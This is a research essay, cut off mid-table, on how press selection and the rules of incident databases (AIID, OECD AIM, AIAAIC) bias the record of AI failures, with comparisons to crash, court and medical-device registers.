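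Selection can also make two factors appear together in the news more often than expected, which is the reverse of complementarity. This should happen when having both factors raises the chance of publication by more than the product of their separate effects. For example, if the chance is 2% with neither factor, 10% with only one and 80% with both, the odds ratio among published events is 1.6. Galtung and Ruge thought that some pairs, such as negative news about elite people, were especially newsworthy, so those pairs might show this pattern.

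The same reasoning applies to factors that vary by degree, such as the size of a loss. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2023), in *Relationship between Collider Bias and Interactions on the Log-Additive Scale*, show that in several standard statistical models, the distortion is proportional to the interaction between the two variables in their effect on the logarithm of the selection probability, so there is no distortion without an interaction. They warn that this result does not generally hold for ratios of percentages, so a researcher looking for complementarity should compare odds.

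Published cases alone can't show where a trade-off comes from, because they reflect only the product of the two terms in the formula. An odds ratio of 0.3 could mean that the factors are independent and selection creates the whole pattern, or that the factors already trade off in the world and selection adds nothing. The link between ordinary victims and physical harm in Atherton's list of incidents is ambiguous in the same way.

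### Filters that multiply

News judgement only partly determines which AI failures reach a public database. The biases at Mengesha and colleagues' six filters multiply together, which affects whether we should expect a trade-off between the factors.

Suppose people recognise a failure as AI-related 10% of the time if the system's role is unclear and 50% of the time if it is clear. A recognised failure then reaches the public 20% of the time if the victim is unknown and always if the victim is famous. The overall chance of becoming public is 2% for a failure with neither a clear AI role nor a famous victim, 10% for a failure with one of the two, and 50% for a failure with both. These are the numbers in case B, so clarity and fame would show no trade-off in the database, even though each makes a failure five times as likely to enter it.

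Two factors can still trade off if they act at the same filter. An editor who already wants a story because the victim is famous may not need it to be surprising as well. If the resulting ratio at that filter is 0.3 and the two factors act independently everywhere else, the ratio for the whole route is also 0.3.

Small trade-offs can also accumulate, because the ratio for the whole route is the product of the ratios at each step. In a chain of eight editors, like the longest ones Galtung and Ruge described, a ratio of 0.9 at each step would give 0.43 overall. Complementarity in the published news could therefore be quite strong even if it was hard to detect in any one editor's decisions.

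### What a test would need

Testing additivity for AI failures requires a record compiled independently of news coverage, such as the mandatory crash reports for automated vehicles. Researchers would score each failure from the original record, without knowing whether it had made the news, and then search a fixed set of outlets for coverage. They could estimate the factors' weights from half of the failures and use them to predict coverage of the other half. If equal weights predicted coverage as well as unequal ones, Galtung and Ruge's simple count would be good enough. If both predicted poorly but a model that included interactions between particular pairs of factors predicted well, that would be evidence against additivity.

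One list of AI failures is probably not enough to estimate the weight of all twelve factors. Crashes take seconds, so crash reports can't show how much frequency matters. Few robotaxi passengers are famous, so the reports also reveal little about the effect of reference to elite people. Estimating the weight of frequency would require a list with both quick and slow harms.

The sample would also have to be large. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten covered events for each weight, or 120 for twelve factors. If journalists cover 1% of failures, the list needs about 12,000 entries. But researchers could score just the 120 covered failures and a random sample of, say, 480 uncovered ones. Medical researchers often do something similar when they compare everyone who has a disease with a small sample of people who don't. Jiang and Ding explain that this doesn't change the odds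 ratio as long as the choice of healthy people doesn't depend on the exposure under study.

### Why reports per incident are a poor measure

It is tempting to avoid all this by using the number of reports that the AIID attaches to each incident. For the five cases, the scores and report counts are:

| Case | Score | AIID reports |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram takeovers | 9 | 2 |
| Discord bans | 8 | 2 |
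| Zoox near miss | 5 | 2 |
| Indore scam | 4 | 1 |
| South African grants | 3 | 3 |

The report counts are too unreliable to show that additivity fails, even though the case with the lowest score has the most reports. The AIID's file on the Instagram takeovers is missing coverage from at least three outlets, including Gizmodo's *Hackers Tricked Meta AI Into Handing Out Access to Major Instagram Accounts*, The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* and Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*. The AIID also counts some reports that are not journalism. One of the two on Discord is the company's own statement, and one of the three on the South African grants comes from the government.

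Richards and colleagues counted 4,743 reports on 962 incidents, an average of about five per incident, with a range from 1 to 58. A single contributor often submits most of the reports on an incident, so the count depends partly on that person's effort. Richards and colleagues therefore decided not to use it as a key factor in their analysis, although it was originally meant to indicate how much interest an incident had attracted. Mengesha and colleagues report that only 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions.

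The number of reports can be misleading even for very serious events. *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database concerns the American strike on an Iranian primary school, which killed at least 150 civilians. At one point in 2026, it had two reports, the same number as for the Zoox robotaxi that hit nothing. The strike's connection with AI was disputed. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. Journalists may therefore have had no reason to mention AI in many articles about the strike, so the number of AI-related reports would be a poor measure of how newsworthy it was.

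Two similar frauds in Indore show how easily someone could over-interpret report counts. In the second, scammers cloned the voice of a woman's cousin and took about $1,080, roughly half the sum taken in the first. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has three reports on her case, including *Report 7000* (2026), but only one on the first. Novelty is a natural explanation, because NDTV's *Scamsters Use AI To Clone Cousin's Voice, Dupe Indore Teacher* reports that police thought hers could be the state's first confirmed case of its kind. But the AIID's file on the first fraud lacks a Free Press Journal article that seems to be about it, and including that article would make the count three to two.

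Searching the same news archives for every failure, over the same number of days, would give a better measure. The searches should use details such as the place and the sum of money, because a search for "AI" would have missed the Free Press Journal's article. They would also identify failures with no coverage, which the AIID's report counts cannot include because every entry starts with at least one report.

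## How incident databases select

After a story about an AI failure is published, a person or a program has to find it, decide whether it describes an incident and check whether the incident is already in the database. Mistakes at these steps can lead to an incident being missed, misinterpreted or counted twice. Each step can also reproduce the press's preferences, weaken them or add a new bias. The three main databases handle these steps differently.

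| | AIID | AIM | AIAAIC Repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the reports | Volunteers and editors | News-monitoring software | The public and editors |
| Who decides what belongs | Editors | Language models | Editors |
| Scope | Alleged harm and near harm | Actual and plausible harm | Incidents, issues and controversies |
| Size | Incident numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | About 19,660 incidents and hazards (December 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) |

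### Who sends reports to the AIID

Mengesha and colleagues counted 123 named contributors, who had made 4,932 submissions by spring 2026. An unknown number of anonymous contributors had made another 934. Most contributors submit one report and a handful have submitted hundreds, so the average of 40 per named contributor is misleading. The most active are current or former editors, according to Richards and colleagues.

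Most contributors submit failures they come across in news articles. This repeats the press's selection and probably strengthens it, because a story that runs in many outlets is more likely to reach a contributor. If each article has a 2% chance of reaching someone who submits it, a story in a single local paper has a 2% chance of entering the database, while a story in 50 outlets has a 64% chance.

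Some contributors search for incidents using keyword alerts, language models and Google Translate. This reduces the effect of press selection, since an alert picks up a small story as easily as a big one. But an alert won't pick up a harm if the journalist never mentioned AI.

The sources are at least varied. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 3,300 reports from about 1,200 websites, an average of fewer than three per site. Contributors also submit organisations' own notices, legal filings, academic articles and social media posts, none of which had to interest a journalist first.

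### What the AIID's editors keep

A contributor fills in a form with the source's title, author, date and full text, and says whether the source describes an incident or an issue. An editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and lists the developer, the deployer, the system and whoever suffered harm. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to check that there was a specific event, that the AI system made a difference to it, that the harm amounted to more than ordinary friction, and that the event doesn't already have an entry.

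None of these checks depends on whether the event was surprising or involved anyone famous, and this is the database's biggest difference from a newspaper. An editor laying out a front page has to drop a small story if a war breaks out the same day, but the AIID has as much room in one week as in any other. Competition from other news, which strongly affected the American networks' coverage of disasters, should therefore stop mattering at this stage.

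Old cases can also enter a database. Atherton's list of incidents for February to April 2026 includes seven deepfake scams from Croatia and Bulgaria that date from 2023 and 2024. One used the likeness of the footballer Luka Modrić, and several others promoted treatments for sore joints and similar complaints. A newspaper would be unlikely to report a two-year-old fake advertisement for a joint remedy.

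The requirement for a specific event turns something like Galtung and Ruge's frequency factor into an editorial rule. Editors must be able to identify what happened, to whom, in what setting and when. If they can't, they usually classify the report as an issue rather than an incident. They also treat a chatbot's wrong answer as an issue, or just a product error, if nobody relied on it.

Editors have not always applied the rule strictly. Paeth and colleagues explain that the AIID includes some harms to society even when no individual victim is identifiable. Their example is an entry about YouTube, whose recommendations reportedly showed more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted an election's result. They describe such cases as among the most important to identify and the hardest to compare with others.

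A chatbot with millions of users can make the same mistake thousands of times, but the unexpectedness factor predicts that journalists will soon lose interest. The AIID lets editors keep repeats that are no longer news by recording them as variants, which are separate incidents that involve the same system as a known incident and have substantially similar causes and harms. Someone still has to report each repeat, however, and few people are likely to do so.

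The number of entries also depends on how much editors put into each one, which doesn't follow from what journalists prefer. If a victim sues a year after the event, the lawsuit becomes another report on the existing incident, so a famous case can't inflate the count just by staying in the news. Even a Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims has only one incident number, as does an American investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. However, the current rules allow separate entries for a whole campaign and for its parts if both are useful.

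### The search of Kosovo's media

Kosovo's 2026 election prompted a search that was close to a natural experiment. Atherton, the AIID's lead editor, wanted to know what the record would look like if he collected earlier incidents that local media had reported but that received little or no attention abroad.

Of the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July, 15 concern Kosovo, which has about 1.6 million people. Kosovo accounts for about a tenth of the new entries but only about one five-thousandth of the world's population. Six of the 15 incidents date from 2025, so anyone reading the local news could have submitted them months earlier.

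The search also changed which kinds of harm seemed common. Fourteen of the 25 political influence operations in the batch come from Kosovo. Without them, the category would fall from second place to a tie for sixth with chatbot harms and AI agent failures.

The number of fake videos in Kosovo presumably didn't depend on whether an editor was looking for them, so most of these incidents must have had a low inclusion probability before the search. Local journalists had already found and published them, so this low probability is good evidence that the distance between Kosovo's newsrooms and the AIID's usual readers had been keeping failures out of the record.

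Atherton chose Kosovo because something was visibly happening there, and political fakes are probably most common during an election. Nobody made the same search in a comparable country without an election, so the result doesn't show that every small country has 15 unrecorded incidents. A fairer design would pick countries at random and spend the same number of hours on each.

In the previous three months, Atherton had been searching news and fact-checking services across the Balkans, and at least 9 of the 22 consumer scams in that batch came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia or Bulgaria, so the Kosovo result was not a fluke.

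The search changed the types of failure on record much less. All 15 cases involve fake or altered pictures or videos, and 14 of them are political. They are about as quick, negative and easy to date as anything in the international news. The search found nothing like an unfair credit-scoring model at a Kosovo bank, either because local newsrooms had not covered anything of the kind or because the search began with election fakes and was not designed to find such cases. Kosovo's politicians also make up a third of the famous victims in the 148 titles. So the search reduced the bias toward powerful and familiar countries, but in doing so it increased the share of incidents involving famous people.

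Atherton's warning against reading such clusters as frequencies also covers the batch's self-driving cars and chatbots, and the database's growth calls for the same caution. The AIID added 108 incident numbers from November 2025 to January 2026, then 109 and 148 in the next two batches. Kosovo accounts for 15 of the 39 extra numbers in the last batch, although the previous batch also had Balkan cases. The newest number rose by 210 between the end of July and the middle of November. Some of that growth must come from the spread of AI agents and deepfakes and some from harder searching, but the numbers alone don't show how much comes from each. They also slightly overstate the number of live entries, since editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

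### How the AIM sorts the news

The OECD's monitor replaces volunteers with software. The OECD describes a process that it has used since November 2024:

1. A news-monitoring service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The OECD retrieves the events that Event Registry has tagged with AI-related concepts, about 1,000 a day.
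2. A small language model reads each event's summary and filters out those that seem to have nothing to do with harm. A larger model then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models classify the individual articles too. If most of an event's articles get a different label from the event itself, the event takes their label.
4. Another model writes the title and summary and fills in details such as severity. It works from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
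5. Software finds the ten existing summaries most similar to the new one, and a model decides whether any of them describes the same thing.

The OECD says in one place that its monitor adds about 10 incidents and hazards a day, and in another that it adds about 30. The monitor grew by roughly 25 entries a day between spring and December 2026, so the higher figure is more accurate. That means the monitor includes only 2% or 3% of AI events.

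The first step repeats the press's selection more strictly than the AIID does, because the OECD relies on what it calls reputable international news outlets. A city's notice about a bus that hit a wall would have to become a news story before it could be included. After that, the software has an advantage over human readers, who can get bored with similar stories. If ten outlets report ten similar robotaxi scrapes, the tenth has about the same chance of being included as the first.

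The third and fourth steps do not filter out distortion. If a robot swings its arm near a worker and misses, but two of three articles describe the worker as injured, the majority rule would label the near miss an incident. The summary would then probably repeat the injury, because the model writes it from the articles, not from an accident report. An outlet's rank does not reliably show whether its reporter checked the story.

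The monitor's earlier method was even closer to Galtung and Ruge's news factors. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, the software processed articles in English and looked for sentences that linked two named things through an AI incident. In the OECD's example, a Tesla on Autopilot killed a 22-year-old named Naibel Leon, so the software could link Tesla with Autopilot, or Autopilot with Leon. This design favours well-known companies and identifiable victims, which builds something like elite status and personification into the software. It would have found very little to link in a sentence about an unnamed lender whose model turned down "some applicants". The definition in use at the time also included unexpectedness, describing an incident as an "unexpected or unintended event".

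In tests, the old classifier had a precision of 89% and a recall of 90%. The recall figure means that it identified 90% of the incidents in a set of example sentences, not that the monitor contained 90% of AI incidents, or even 90% of those in the news. The OECD is now relabelling its older entries with the new method, which should remove some mistakes but presumably can't recover articles that the old classifier missed. It would therefore be unwise to read much into a change around November 2024.

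### Several entries for one incident

The AIM attaches new articles to an event for four days, to capture the peak of coverage. The OECD warns that later articles will probably be recorded as a separate event. The similarity check in the last step should catch some of these duplicates, but evidently not all, since Mengesha and colleagues found many.

If a family blames a chatbot for a death and sues in January, with a hearing in June and a jury verdict in November, the AIID should have one incident with at least three reports, while the AIM could have three incidents. Someone's loss of $2,000 to a cloned voice gets a day of coverage and one entry. The four-day window therefore exaggerates continuity and does not especially favour sudden events. A slow harm that goes through the courts can produce several entries, while a crash that everyone forgets within a week produces one.

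The AIM also collects composite stories, which are articles about a pattern, a warning or a general risk rather than a particular event. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem when they searched both databases for their study of chatbots and self-harm in the US.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AIM | 8 | 77 |
| Individual cases in those entries | 1 | 3 |
| Matching entries in the AIID | 2 | 12 |
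| Individual cases in those entries | 2 | 6 |

Raw AIM entries on self-harm grew almost tenfold in a year, but 77 entries came down to three cases once Mengesha and colleagues had removed duplicates and composite stories. In spring 2026 the AIM had about ten times as many entries as the AIID, yet it yielded three individual cases for 2025 and the AIID yielded six. A bigger database is therefore not always more complete, although the comparison is slightly unequal because the AIID's six cases include suicidal thoughts as well as actual self-harm.

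The AIID also has composite entries, which made up three of its 12 matches for 2025. Another three were safety tests of chatbots. One composite entry was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking. Mengesha and colleagues had a language model estimate the number of harmful conversations behind each entry, and the total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. The rise came almost entirely from OpenAI's published statistic and one assessment of harmful chatbot characters, but it would look like a surge in victims to anyone counting them.

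It would still be a shame to delete entries based on composite stories, because such a story may be the only way for harmful conversations that stay private to enter a news-based record. Composite stories weaken the preference for single, dated events, but they make the count of entries close to meaningless. Researchers could keep them in a separate list.

The AIM lists product announcements as hazards, and its software also classed a limited test of AI summaries on YouTube as a hazard because the summaries might reduce video views and therefore creators' income. In another case, the software classed an anonymous, unverified account of job losses as an incident because it described actual harm. An AIID editor would have read the source before accepting it.

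### AIAAIC and its controversies

The AIAAIC Repository has the widest scope of the three. Its full name includes controversies as well as incidents, and it has a particular focus on job losses, environmental damage and misleading marketing. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure*, report that it had 1,009 incidents and 411 issues in September 2024. The AIID had 759 incidents at the time.

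Agarwal and Nene object to some of the entries that the wider scope lets in. They argue that smog from the gas turbines at an xAI data centre and industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre are not AI incidents, because no AI application caused the harm. They also think a copyright lawsuit over the data used to train OpenAI's models may not fit the OECD's definition. The AIID would probably exclude all three as well, since its editors may not count an event merely because an AI company was involved or because someone collected data for training.

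The turbines are irrelevant to someone studying how AI systems malfunction, but it would be strange to leave them out of a record of the harm the AI industry does. Air pollution is also a good example of a slow harm, and AIAAIC included it even though its definition of an incident requires something "sudden".

The wider scope creates two problems, however. A controversy requires public argument, so including controversies makes publicity part of the entry requirement. The wider scope also favours famous companies in a new way, because xAI can gain an entry for its turbines while a cement works with identical turbines would not, however much it polluted. Anyone counting entries per company should first separate what the AI did from what the company did.

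AIAAIC's data are also hard to compare with the AIID's. Agarwal and Nene note that AIAAIC records the country and sector of each incident but not who was affected, while the AIID does the reverse. AIAAIC also restricts its data on harms to paying members, so there is no simple way to check whether the repository with the wider scope has more ordinary victims.

### Uses of a biased record

None of the three databases can contain a failure that nobody reported, and the people who run them say so. The OECD says its entries are probably only a subset of the world's incidents and hazards. Atherton calls the AIID's work "always a fraction of the unreported (or underreported) reality".

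For some purposes this hardly matters. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can happen, however the case came to light. Mengesha and colleagues also use the databases to set a lower bound on harm, reasoning that there can't be less harm than is already on file. The bound holds if someone has removed the duplicates and the allegations are true.

Richards and colleagues accept that the AIID has not achieved its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, as aviation databases do. News articles rarely contain enough technical detail. The researcher Carl Macrae identified 24 sources of risk in the case of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018, but he could draw on published reports by official investigators, which most AI incidents don't have.

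News articles do record how people react to a failure. Richards and colleagues therefore treat the AIID as evidence about who answers for a failure, who demands an answer and who gets one. They found tentative signs that an organisation harmed by AI gets a more substantial response than an individual user does, such as a formal investigation instead of a blog post. They also considered failures that look outrageous but caused no controversy, which may show what people have come to tolerate. Only 5.8% of the incidents added since the AIID began recording responses include a response of any kind.

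Richards and colleagues acknowledge that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. They instead compare similar incidents that did and did not get a response. This is a sensible way to use a biased record because the incidents don't have to be typical. The comparison can still be biased if a response helps get an incident into the record, which seems likely because a company's apology is itself news.

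Suppose 10,000 incidents harm individuals and 10,000 harm organisations, and companies respond to 10% of each. An incident that harms an individual has a 1% chance of entering the database if the company doesn't respond and a 10% chance if it does. For organisations, which get attention more easily, the chances are 10% and 20%. The database would then contain 190 incidents that harmed individuals, 100 of them with a response, and 1,100 that harmed organisations, 200 of them with a response. Companies would seem to respond to 53% of the incidents that harmed individuals and only 18% of those that harmed organisations, although the actual rate was 10% for both.

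## Registers that do not depend on the press

To test for press selection, researchers need a baseline from outside the press. The best candidates are registers, which are records that a law or an official procedure requires people to fill in. The most promising registers for AI cover crashes of automated vehicles, court decisions on invented citations, and injuries involving medical devices. Only the crash reports seem to have a published comparison with an incident database.

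### Who has to report a crash

In the United States, 106 named companies must report certain crashes to the road safety regulator, NHTSA. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* distinguishes two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as Waymo's, does all the driving in the conditions it is designed for. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, steers and controls speed while a human driver pays attention. For both, a crash is reportable only if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

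The current thresholds took effect in June 2025, according to NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*:

| What happened | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within 5 days | No report |
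| Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the hitting | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

Before June 2025, companies had to report every crash of an automated driving system, however small.

NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable crashes of automated driving systems a year, and 3,704 of Level 2 systems. It calls the Level 2 figure a high-end estimate, and the figure for automated driving systems looks high too. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies had reported 927 crashes of autonomous vehicles in the 12 months before June 2026.

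California has its own register. *AVOID* (2023), a dataset of automated-vehicle crashes, explains that companies testing such vehicles there had 10 days to report any collision that caused death, injury or any amount of property damage. On 28 April 2026, the state aligned its collision reports with the federal ones and extended the duty to companies whose vehicles are past the testing stage. Those companies had previously sent the state their crash data voluntarily. If the federal government scraps its reporting order, companies in California will still have to file the same reports with the state.

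### Which crashes reach the AIID

In the published comparison, Abraham and colleagues found that the AIID's monthly counts hardly correlated with California's. They also sorted each month in both records into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with the 9.7% expected by chance. California's reports also show shifts in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023 that do not appear in the AIID. The researchers give the length of the comparison as 85 months, but their dates span only 74, so the exact percentages may be wrong, though the error would have to be very large for the true agreement to be good.

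This comparison concerns only the number of incidents. To examine which crashes get attention, one can make a small comparison using Atherton's list of 148 incidents. Selecting every title about a driverless passenger vehicle in the United States gives seven Waymo cases and three Zoox cases.

| What the title describes | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A collision that reportedly injured someone | 2 |
| Damage from a flood or a firework | 2 |
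| No crash | 6 |

The six cases without a crash include the Waymo on the light-rail tracks, another that got in the way of an ambulance, and a Zoox that drove into a smoky fire scene. A crash register wouldn't include them. The two records therefore overlap little, since the AIID contains strange events that weren't crashes and lacks hundreds of crashes that are in the register.

By a rough estimate, the AIID recorded about 1% of the crashes that companies reported. Companies reported about 77 crashes a month, or about 460 in six months. From May to July the AIID added at most four entries that could match a reportable crash, and Atherton's groupings for February to April could include one more, for a total of at most five. The true share could be somewhat higher or lower, because some crashes will enter the database later and the second batch partly reflects what Atherton was researching.

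The register includes crashes that weren't AI failures, so we can't conclude that journalists ignored 99% of AI failures. A robotaxi that another driver hits at a red light can appear in the register although its software did nothing wrong. The AIID's editors would exclude such a crash because it would probably have happened with a human at the wheel. The California State Assembly cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous-vehicle crashes reported to the state from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions, and many of these were presumably the other driver's fault. If the editors would exclude half of the reported crashes, the AIID's coverage of the rest would be about 2%.

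The register also shows that about nine in ten crashes of autonomous vehicles hurt nobody. Since 2021, companies have reported more than 2,000 crashes in California, Arizona and Texas, but only 218 crashes in the whole country involved injuries, and two people died. Of the 218, 183 involved minor injuries and seven involved serious ones. By contrast, both collisions in Atherton's list reportedly hurt someone. This fits the threshold factor, though two collisions are very little evidence.

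The six cases without a crash are harder to explain by severity. A car that drives into a closed construction zone and hits nothing does less harm than one that dents a stranger's door, yet cases like the dented door seem to be missing. Unexpectedness is the more natural explanation, because drivers dent doors every day but few stop on railway tracks until their passenger gets out and leaves.

The ten titles show no sign that the record favours the most famous company. Waymo accounts for seven of them, and Mengesha and colleagues state that it accounts for 68% of the federal crash reports. The sample is too small to reveal a modest preference, and Zoox, which has the other three titles, belongs to Amazon. Without the federal crash reports as a baseline, seven Waymo cases out of ten would look like a fixation on a famous company.

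On 6 May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride, a less famous company, after identifying 16 crashes in which its vehicles had changed lanes into other cars, failed to slow down or hit stationary objects. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, only one crash caused an injury, which was minor. The crashes were too dull to be news individually, but TechCrunch and Reuters covered the investigation once NHTSA had grouped them together. None of the 148 titles mentions Avride.

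### What the crash reports leave out

A crash register leaves out dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether a software update had kept Waymo's robotaxis from driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* adds that most of the reported incidents happened after the date on which Waymo said the update was complete, and that Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. These are near misses that could have hurt children, but the crash-reporting rules don't cover them until a car hits someone. The rules also exclude most interference with emergency services, which the head of NHTSA called a "clear pattern", according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026).

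The California State Assembly reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates robotaxis, knew about those stalled in traffic only from social media and news reports. San Francisco's transport officials had warned in 2023 that the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, because many cars stalled late at night when few people were around to see them.

California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026) now requires companies to report the number of miles driven and each time a driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and needs a human to drive it away. The first quarterly reports were due by 30 September 2026. A stalled car is a mild and increasingly familiar failure, so these reports should allow a much better test of negativity and unexpectedness than crash reports do. For instance, a researcher could check whether a car that stalls for an hour is less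 likely to make the news than one that blocks an ambulance for two minutes.

At the same time, California also stopped requiring companies to report disengagements, in which the automated system shuts off because it has failed or a test driver needs to take over. Some of the new reports cover similar events, but not in the same way, so researchers have lost a long series of data on failures that mostly ended without harm.

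Even a crash may not get into the register, because a company has to report only those it learns about. Robotaxis send their operators detailed data, but many cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners and transmit little. NHTSA warns that the manufacturers of these cars may never hear of a crash unless the owner tells them. A company whose cars transmit more data can therefore appear to have more crashes than a rival whose cars are no safer.

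Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items in their reports confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the narrative of what happened. NHTSA also removes the exact date. The remaining information may be enough to count a crash but not to understand it. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, described an investigation that had identified three more deaths involving Tesla's systems, and asked how much the public can learn from redacted records. The crashes were in the register, but someone outside the agency still had to work out which entries they were.

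A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee an honest report. In October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before the dragging began.

The June 2025 change to the federal rules also complicates comparisons over time, because it let companies stop reporting some minor crashes. The new thresholds may explain part of the fall in crashes per mile that Mengesha and colleagues estimated for 2025. At the 2024 rate, the miles driven in 2025 would have produced about 1,760 crashes instead of the 1,021 on record. For the new thresholds to explain the whole difference, companies would have had to leave out about 740 minor crashes in the second half of the year. That seems too many, but a smaller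 effect is likely. The Assembly's figure for the following period, 927 crashes, is lower than the 2025 total even though robotaxis were spreading, which also suggests that the rules made some difference.

The federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the crash reports are therefore good for noticing problems but cannot support claims that one system is safer than another. The missing mileage matters less for comparisons with the news, because a researcher who wants to know which crashes journalists chose to cover needs a list of crashes rather than mileage.

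### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent legal precedents, and lawyers sometimes submit them to judges. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public list of court decisions about such filings. The list had several hundred entries by late 2025. No one seems to have published a comparison between it and the AIID.

Courts detect invented citations unusually well. The opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look up every case the other side cites, the judge may look them up too, and an invented case is easy to recognise because it can't be found. A decision about it then creates an official record, even if the press doesn't report it.

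Lists of court decisions also have gaps. If the parties settle, or a lawyer quietly corrects the mistake, the judge may never write about it. Many lower courts don't publish their decisions online. A judge can also describe an invented citation without mentioning AI, so someone has to guess whether AI produced it.

Of Atherton's 148 titles, 11 describe AI-related false citations, quotations or legal errors in a court or tribunal. Eight concern American cases in which lawyers apparently filed the material. The other three involve a person in Arizona without a lawyer, Britain's Crown Prosecution Service, and an Indian tribunal that itself reportedly relied on invented precedents. Eleven new entries in three months suggest that the AIID contains only a small part of what courts have dealt with.

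Two of the eight American cases involve very prominent law firms, Boies Schiller and Sullivan & Cromwell. Whether that is too many depends on how much of the legal work such firms do. If they produce 5% of filings with AI errors, eight cases chosen at random would include two or more from these firms about 6% of the time. If they produce 1%, this would happen about 0.3% of the time. The 1% figure seems closer to the truth, since few of the many lawyers in the United States work at firms this well known. Famous firms are therefore probably over-represented, but this conclusion rests on two cases and an assumed percentage. Counting the famous firms in Charlotin's list would provide a measured percentage.

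The titles also differ in a way that Galtung and Ruge would have expected. Sanctions are mentioned in the titles of four of the six cases involving other American lawyers, but in neither of the two involving prominent firms. Perhaps an unknown lawyer has to be punished before anyone takes an interest, while a mistake is enough when the firm is Sullivan & Cromwell. Both prominent firms are named in the titles, while the others appear as "four lawyers" or "California immigration attorneys".

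Some explanations have nothing to do with journalists' tastes. Large firms tend to handle large cases, which reporters already follow and where the other side can afford to check every citation. A mistake by an expensive firm is also more informative in one respect, because it shows that money and several layers of review don't prevent the problem.

### Strokes during sinus surgery

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs the third register. Manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their medical devices may have caused or contributed to. They must also report malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again, even if nobody was hurt. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients may report problems voluntarily. The FDA publishes most of these reports without patients' names, and warns that a report doesn't prove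 the device was at fault.

The AIID's Incident 1528 concerns the TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. According to the incident's title, the AI-enabled system allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023. The database added the case about three years later. A few months earlier, it had added a similar case from 2022, in which a navigation system allegedly gave faulty guidance during sinus surgery and the patient also had a stroke.

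There seems to be no published comparison between the FDA's reports and coverage of AI failures. Atherton's groupings for February to July 2026 give a partial view of the coverage. Of the 257 incidents added in those six months, three involve clinical devices or alerts: the two strokes, and an apparently AI-generated sepsis alert that might have led to harmful treatment if a clinician had not stepped in. The strokes are about as severe as a medical injury can be without killing the patient.

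The FDA's rules should capture much milder events. If a navigation system shows an instrument a few millimetres from its true position and the surgeon notices in time, the manufacturer may have to report a malfunction, even though the patient would have no injury to sue over or describe to a journalist. To compare these reports fairly with news coverage, a researcher would collect every report on one device over several years, rate each event's severity from the report alone, and then search the news for it. The search would probably find coverage of a handful of strokes and none of the far more numerous malfunctions.

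The hard part of using the FDA's reports is attributing failures to AI. The reports concern devices, so a researcher has to find out which devices contained AI at the time and then whether the AI had anything to do with the failure. If an instrument ends up in the wrong place, the cause could be the AI, some other part of the software, a badly attached sensor or the surgeon. The report may not give the cause, perhaps because the hospital doesn't know it.

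Comparing the number of reports about a device before and after its manufacturer added AI to it can mislead, because the number of operations may have grown over the same period. News coverage could also affect the register, because surgeons who read about a lawsuit over a stroke may recall similar trouble with the same device and report it. A sudden rise in reports after such a story would then be partly due to the press, even though the register is supposed to be independent of it.

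### What the reporting laws select

Cars, courtrooms and medical devices had official records long before AI incidents became a concern. Most AI systems used elsewhere have no such records, so legislators have begun to create AI-specific reporting duties.

| Law | Who must report | When it applies | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems | August 2026 in the Act's original timetable | No duty to publish reports |
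| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Since August 2025 | No duty to publish reports |
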